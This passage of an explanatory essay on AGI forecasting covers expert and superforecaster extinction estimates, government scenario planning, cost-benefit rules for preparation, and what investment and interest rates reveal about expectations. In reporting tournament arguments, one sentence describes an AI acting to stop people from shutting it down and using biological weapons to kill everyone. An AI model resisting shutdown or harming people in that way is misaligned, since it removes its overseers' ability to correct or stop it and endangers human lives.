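Some harm from persuasion is likely with or without AGI, so someone who thinks AGI is impossible has little reason to worry less about it. Almost all the risk of losing control, however, comes from scenarios in which AGI is built. Forecasts about paid work can also be separated by whether AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel implied roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. A forecaster who accepted that figure and thought AGI had a 50 per cent chance of ending most paid work would see a 20 per cent chance that AGI will arrive by 2050 and have that effect.

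### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Few groups have separately estimated the chance of AGI and the chance of disaster if it comes. One exception is the participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, so these estimates exclude futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

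Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. A survey after the tournament shows where they disagreed. It asked for the chance that AGI would arrive by 2070, and the chance of human extinction by 2100 if it did. It asked the same about transformative AI, defined as world output growing by more than 15 per cent in a year.

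| Milestone by 2070 | Group | Chance of the milestone | Chance of extinction by 2100 if it happens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Superforecasters | 13% | 1% | 0.13% |
| AGI | AI experts | 20% | 6% | 1.2% |
| Growth above 15% | Superforecasters | 3.8% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Growth above 15% | AI experts | 15% | 3% | 0.45% |

For AGI, the two groups' estimates of extinction risk, found by multiplying the chance of AGI by the chance of extinction if it arrives, differ about ninefold. The experts thought AGI one and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction six times as likely if it arrived. Adopting the experts' view of feasibility would raise a superforecaster's estimate from 0.13 to 0.2 per cent, while adopting only their view of the danger would raise it to 0.78 per cent. Most of this disagreement is therefore about what AGI would do rather than whether anyone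 can build it.

For the growth milestone, the disagreement is split more evenly between how likely the growth is and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The experts thought such growth about four times as likely, and extinction three times as likely if it happened. How much of a dispute about risk is about feasibility therefore depends partly on which milestone forecasters are asked about.

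Some of the disagreement about danger is about timing. When the survey extended the deadline for extinction from 2100 to 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate of its probability rose from 1 to 3 per cent and the experts' from 6 to 7 per cent. The experts' estimate was therefore six times the superforecasters' for 2100, but little more than twice theirs for 2200.

The arguments behind the figures fit this division. On feasibility, Hadshar reports that teams disagreed about whether scaling would keep working or AI needed another breakthrough. One team thought a catastrophe on the scale they were considering would probably require AGI. On danger, sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult because people would defend themselves and millions live in remote places. Others answered that AI might have a reason to stop people from shutting it down,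 could use biological weapons or new technologies, and might need to succeed only once.

These figures are rough because only 23 AI experts and 78 superforecasters answered the conditional questions, and the later survey offered no reward for accuracy. They also seem inconsistent with forecasts from the tournament itself, in which at most 31 of these superforecasters and only five of the AI experts estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed by 2050. The median was 21 per cent for the superforecasters and 46 per cent for the experts, well above the 13 and 20 per cent that the larger groups later gave for AGI by 2070. Bostrom might accept a much weaker system than the survey's definition, which requires cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly.

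The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated how quickly language models would improve. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, the experts had given the actual result a 21.4 per cent chance and the superforecasters 9.3 per cent. These errors are a reason for both groups, especially the superforecasters, to raise their estimates of the chance of AGI, but they are not evidence about what AGI would do. If the AI experts replaced their 20 per cent for AGI by 2070 with the 40 per cent by 2050 implied by the 2026 panel, and kept their 6 per cent for extinction if it arrives, their combined chance of AGI and extinction would double to 2.4 per cent.

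## How governments and investors plan while experts disagree

Governments have to pass laws, and companies have to order chips, before anyone knows which experts are right about AGI. Several official bodies have responded by publishing sets of scenarios instead of a single forecast. Investors rarely publish scenarios, but their spending and the interest rates they accept give some evidence of what they expect.

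### Why officials publish scenarios

A minister who is told there is a 30 per cent chance of AGI by 2035 still has to work out what to do. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because a probability doesn't show whether a particular policy would change it. They compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is.

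The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which people don't even know the range of possible outcomes. A single forecast can hide this uncertainty. If half the experts expect AI progress to plateau and half expect it to accelerate rapidly, the average forecast describes a future that few of them expect. The office gives no probabilities and assumes that the government takes no new action, so that departments can test their plans against each scenario. But departments can't tell from the scenarios alone how much to spend preparing for each one.

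The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, has the widest official backing. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the report's scenarios for 2030 range from stagnation to AI that exceeds human cognitive performance. The report took its four scenarios from the OECD's analysis, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

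### The assumptions inside the scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out the OECD scenarios. Each scenario is based on an assumption about how far present methods can go, expressed as a number. The starting point is METR's 50 per cent time horizon for software tasks, which in 2025 was about 137 minutes and doubling every seven months.

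| Scenario | Assumption about methods | Assumption about doubling | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Present methods hit fundamental limits and nothing replaces them | It stops after one more doubling | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | Deep learning matures and the easy gains are gone | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
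| Progress continues | Scaling or new algorithms keep working | It stays at seven months | 24 days | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Scaling, breakthroughs and AI's help with research reinforce one another | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

The last assumption is stronger than it looks. If each doubling takes nine-tenths as long as the one before, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

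7 + 7 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.9² + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months.

In theory, AI could therefore do tasks of any length within six years. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 per cent figure "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that AI would reach the level of this scenario in 2027 if each doubling were 30 per cent faster than the last, in 2034 if it were 3 per cent faster, and by 2037 with no acceleration.

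The OECD's figure for stalled progress was out of date by the month it was published, February 2026, because the analysis used information only up to October 2025. By February, as the Government Office for Science notes, METR's horizon had already reached 12 hours, three times the length that the scenario gives for 2030. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario assumes.

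Variations on the four scenarios cover more specific doubts. Hobbs and colleagues score AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, where 5 is roughly human level. In "Forgetful AI", progress continues but memory and learning stay at 3, a case close to the worry about continual learning. In "Digital-Only AI", physical manipulation stays at 2. AGI is a variation on the accelerating-progress scenario, with every ability at 5.

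The scenarios are less useful for working out why progress has slowed, because Hobbs and colleagues allow a stall to come from limits in the method, a fall in investment, public caution or government policy. The scenarios also can't be used to test Landgrebe and Smith's claim that AGI is impossible, because any of the first three could happen if the claim were true. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly described AI in 2030 as being at the level of the two middle scenarios, though all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible and some doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

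The Government Office for Science considers what AI can do separately from how people use it, and describes two futures in which AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In one, people stay involved in most work, many new jobs appear and the economy booms. In the other, companies remove people from most tasks and much of the profit goes abroad. A department that plans only for how capable AI becomes would miss this difference.

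The office's method also favours variety over likelihood. For its first set, in 2023, it chose five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The five scenarios are therefore not necessarily equally likely.

### When preparation is worth its cost

To decide how much to prepare, a government still needs at least a rough probability. In the simplest case, preparation costs C and avoids a loss of L if AGI arrives. It is worth paying for if p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability of AGI, or

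p > C / L.

Suppose a laboratory for testing dangerous models costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if AGI arrives by 2035. The threshold for building it is a 2 per cent chance of AGI by then. The optimist and sceptic in the earlier invented example put that chance at 54 and 19 per cent, so both should build it. For a $40 billion programme for displaced workers that would prevent $100 billion of harm, the threshold is 40 per cent, so only the optimist should fund it. Their disagreement about feasibility affects the decision only when the threshold falls between their two probabilities.

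Many preparations are also useful without AGI. If B is the benefit when AGI does not arrive, the rule becomes

p > (C − B) / (L − B).

If the laboratory prevented $800 million of damage caused by ordinary AI, the probability of AGI needed to justify building it would fall from 2 to about 0.4 per cent. If it prevented more damage of this kind than it cost, even someone certain that AGI is impossible should build the laboratory.

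The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) uses the term "no-regrets" for steps that do not require a confident forecast. It reports on a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025, who broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for early planning. The resulting options include independent testing of models, war games and a government-wide coordination centre. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, helped organise and fund the event, so the guests may have been more worried about AI than a typical group of experts.

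Sarma and colleagues warn that the costs of preparing early are easy to underestimate. Regulation can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct open-source software and defensive uses of AI, and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. If the testing laboratory came with licensing rules that imposed another $9 billion of such costs, the threshold would rise from 2 to 20 per cent, just above the sceptic's 19. Disagreement about hidden costs can therefore change the decision even when nobody changes their mind about AGI.

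The rule can also justify almost any expense if L is large enough. L should include only the loss that a particular measure would avoid, and most measures would remove only a small part of the danger. Someone who instead includes the entire loss from human extinction may get a threshold close to zero for every proposal.

Preparations also have to be ready in time. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes need years of legislative and administrative work. If a programme takes five years to build, p should be the chance that AGI arrives after those five years, while the programme is still useful. A forecaster who is almost certain that AGI will arrive within two years therefore has less reason to start a slow programme than one who expects it in ten, and should favour measures that take months.

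Acting on a forecast can make it harder to correct. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which chip companies used to coordinate their investment. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that larger language models will lead to AGI can similarly attract money and researchers to those models, leaving fewer people to find an alternative if the forecast is wrong. Laws can have the same effect. A rule that applies only above a certain amount of training compute rests on the assumption that dangerous abilities come from large training runs, and might not cover a small model that uses a better method.

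### Signs that a plan needs to change

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations should prompt a review. Their examples include an AI completing weeks-long software projects without help and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. But Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic responses, because AI has already passed many supposed milestones without a dramatic change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully specify beforehand.

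They also match different policies to different evidence:

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a dangerous ability first exists | Waiting for wide use may be too late |
| Research and infrastructure | Continuously | Stopping and restarting wastes years of work |
| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | Governments can measure these effects, if they have built the programmes beforehand |

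Test scores make poor triggers because they can change faster than official plans. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath as tests on which leading models were still well below expert level. Five months later, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 95 per cent on both ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath's hardest tier. Under their scheme, this is evidence that present methods can produce real reasoning, so anyone planning around the April assessment should already have reviewed it. Their trigger about research automation may last longer, but only the AI companies have the data to measure it well, and competition gives them a reason to keep it private.

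Planners also have to agree on what has happened. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised an American president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company had claimed to have crossed a threshold for AGI and asked for government support. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage wanted to bypass normal government procedures.

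### Paying for alternatives to larger models

A research funder can respond to the dispute by supporting several approaches at once, as RAND's *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) recommended. According to AEI, the report argued that language models often sound confident when wrong, fail when someone rephrases a simple problem, and face shortages of good text and affordable energy. It recommended funding alternatives as well, from neural networks that incorporate the laws of physics to computers modelled on the brain. Later models have weakened some of these criticisms, but the recommendation still makes sense if there is a reasonable chance that scaling will fall short.

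*Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) uses history to counter the impression that "AI is done, except for the scaling". It was written for the Computing Community Consortium, an American group that promotes computing research. Symbolic AI, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each seemed to begin a new age, but later approaches superseded all of them. The American federal government funded alternatives long before anyone could tell which would succeed.

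They propose six directions, which they call possible but not necessarily likely. Neuro-symbolic AI is the hybrid approach that Marcus favours. Multi-agent AI divides work among specialised programs, and human-centred AI builds in social understanding so that people and machines can work together. All three can run on existing chips. Embodied AI learns through a robot's contact with the world. Only neuromorphic and quantum AI depend on a different kind of computer.

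The six directions are very different bets. Hobbs and colleagues report that developers already use teams of AI agents, so that idea no longer depends on public money. They also report expert assessments that quantum machine learning is unlikely to be practical within ten years. If each direction had an independent 5 per cent chance of supplying what present methods lack, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. If all six depended on the same undiscovered idea, the chance would be only 5 per cent.

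Even people who believe in scaling could support public funding for alternatives such as neuromorphic computing, because private companies already spend so much on large models. Another $1 billion of public money would add less than 0.2 per cent to what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026, but it could transform a small field. The argument against this funding is that good researchers are scarce and might achieve more by improving the methods that work. University researchers also have an interest in recommending the funding, because they would receive much of it.

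### What capital spending implies

The largest technology companies are investing far more. Hobbs and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs projection that the five highest-spending American companies would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026 together. Tom's Hardware later reported that four companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026 alone, 77 per cent more than the year before. The companies announced these plans with their first-quarter results, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised theirs. Sarma and colleagues compare such sums with Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, which received about $500 million over a decade.

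A rough calculation shows how much revenue this requires. Suppose all $725 billion goes on AI equipment that lasts five years, and investors want a return of 10 per cent a year. The equipment has to earn about $191 billion a year after running costs. If electricity, staff and other running costs take 40 per cent of revenue, the companies need sales of about $320 billion a year to justify one year's investment. If they invest the same amount every year, they will eventually need five times as much, about $1.6 trillion a year.

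The first figure, $320 billion, does not require AGI. American employers pay more than $10 trillion a year in wages, so it is about 3 per cent of the wage bill. An assistant that saved 27 per cent of the time on 12 per cent of working hours would save about that much, though customers would not pay the full amount they saved. Repeating the investment every year would require savings on more than half of all American working hours, or many foreign customers. Continued spending at this rate is therefore much stronger evidence of high expectations than one year of it.

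Companies may also invest because they fear their rivals. Suppose a company can spend $100 billion on data centres, and would lose $1 trillion if a competitor developed AGI while it stayed out. By the earlier rule, it should invest if it puts the chance of that loss above 10 per cent. If ordinary cloud customers would pay back $60 billion whatever happened, the threshold falls to 4 per cent. So an observer can't tell from the investment whether the company's managers put the chance of AGI at 5 per cent or 90 per cent.

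Sarma and colleagues add that the companies making the boldest forecasts often spend the most, so their investment is not independent support for those forecasts. These companies also have few other attractive ways to invest so much money. Hobbs and colleagues note that data centres both serve existing customers and train new models. The spending shows that managers expect strong demand for AI, but it is weak evidence about whether they expect AGI.

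### What interest rates imply

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used the bond market to infer what investors expected from AI (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis). They argued that the expectation of advanced AI should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer want to spend more now, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to get them to lend. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Long-term real rates were low, with thirty-year inflation-protected American bonds paying less than 2 per cent, so they concluded that markets did not expect either outcome within about thirty years.

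The standard formula behind this argument is

r ≈ ρ + δ + θ × g,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. With ρ at 1 per cent, θ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2 per cent gives a rate of about 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives a rate of about 31.

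A thirty-year bond would respond much less if explosive growth were distant and uncertain. Suppose consumption grows by 2 per cent a year for twenty years, after which there is some chance that growth jumps to 30 per cent for the last ten. With the same values for impatience and steady consumption, the yearly rate on the bond would be:

| Chance of explosive growth after year 20 | Thirty-year real rate |
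|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that bond investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but they don't rule out that investors see a one-in-ten chance of it. The formula is also too crude to detect a difference of 0.3 points, since it predicts a rate of 3 per cent even without AGI, well above the actual rate in early 2023. And investors might expect AGI but agree with the economists who think it would raise growth to only about 3.5 per cent, in which case rates would hardly move.

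Critics also question whether people who expect AGI would save less. Workers who fear that machines will take their jobs may save more, so that they own some capital when wages fall, which would push interest rates down. Others doubt that bond prices reflect careful thought about AI. Pension funds buy long-term bonds to match their future payments. A trader who bets against those bonds could lose money for years before other investors changed their minds, and would never collect if AI caused extinction.

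Higher interest rates would be ambiguous too, because heavy borrowing by companies building data centres and by governments with large deficits pushes rates up whether or not anyone expects AGI.
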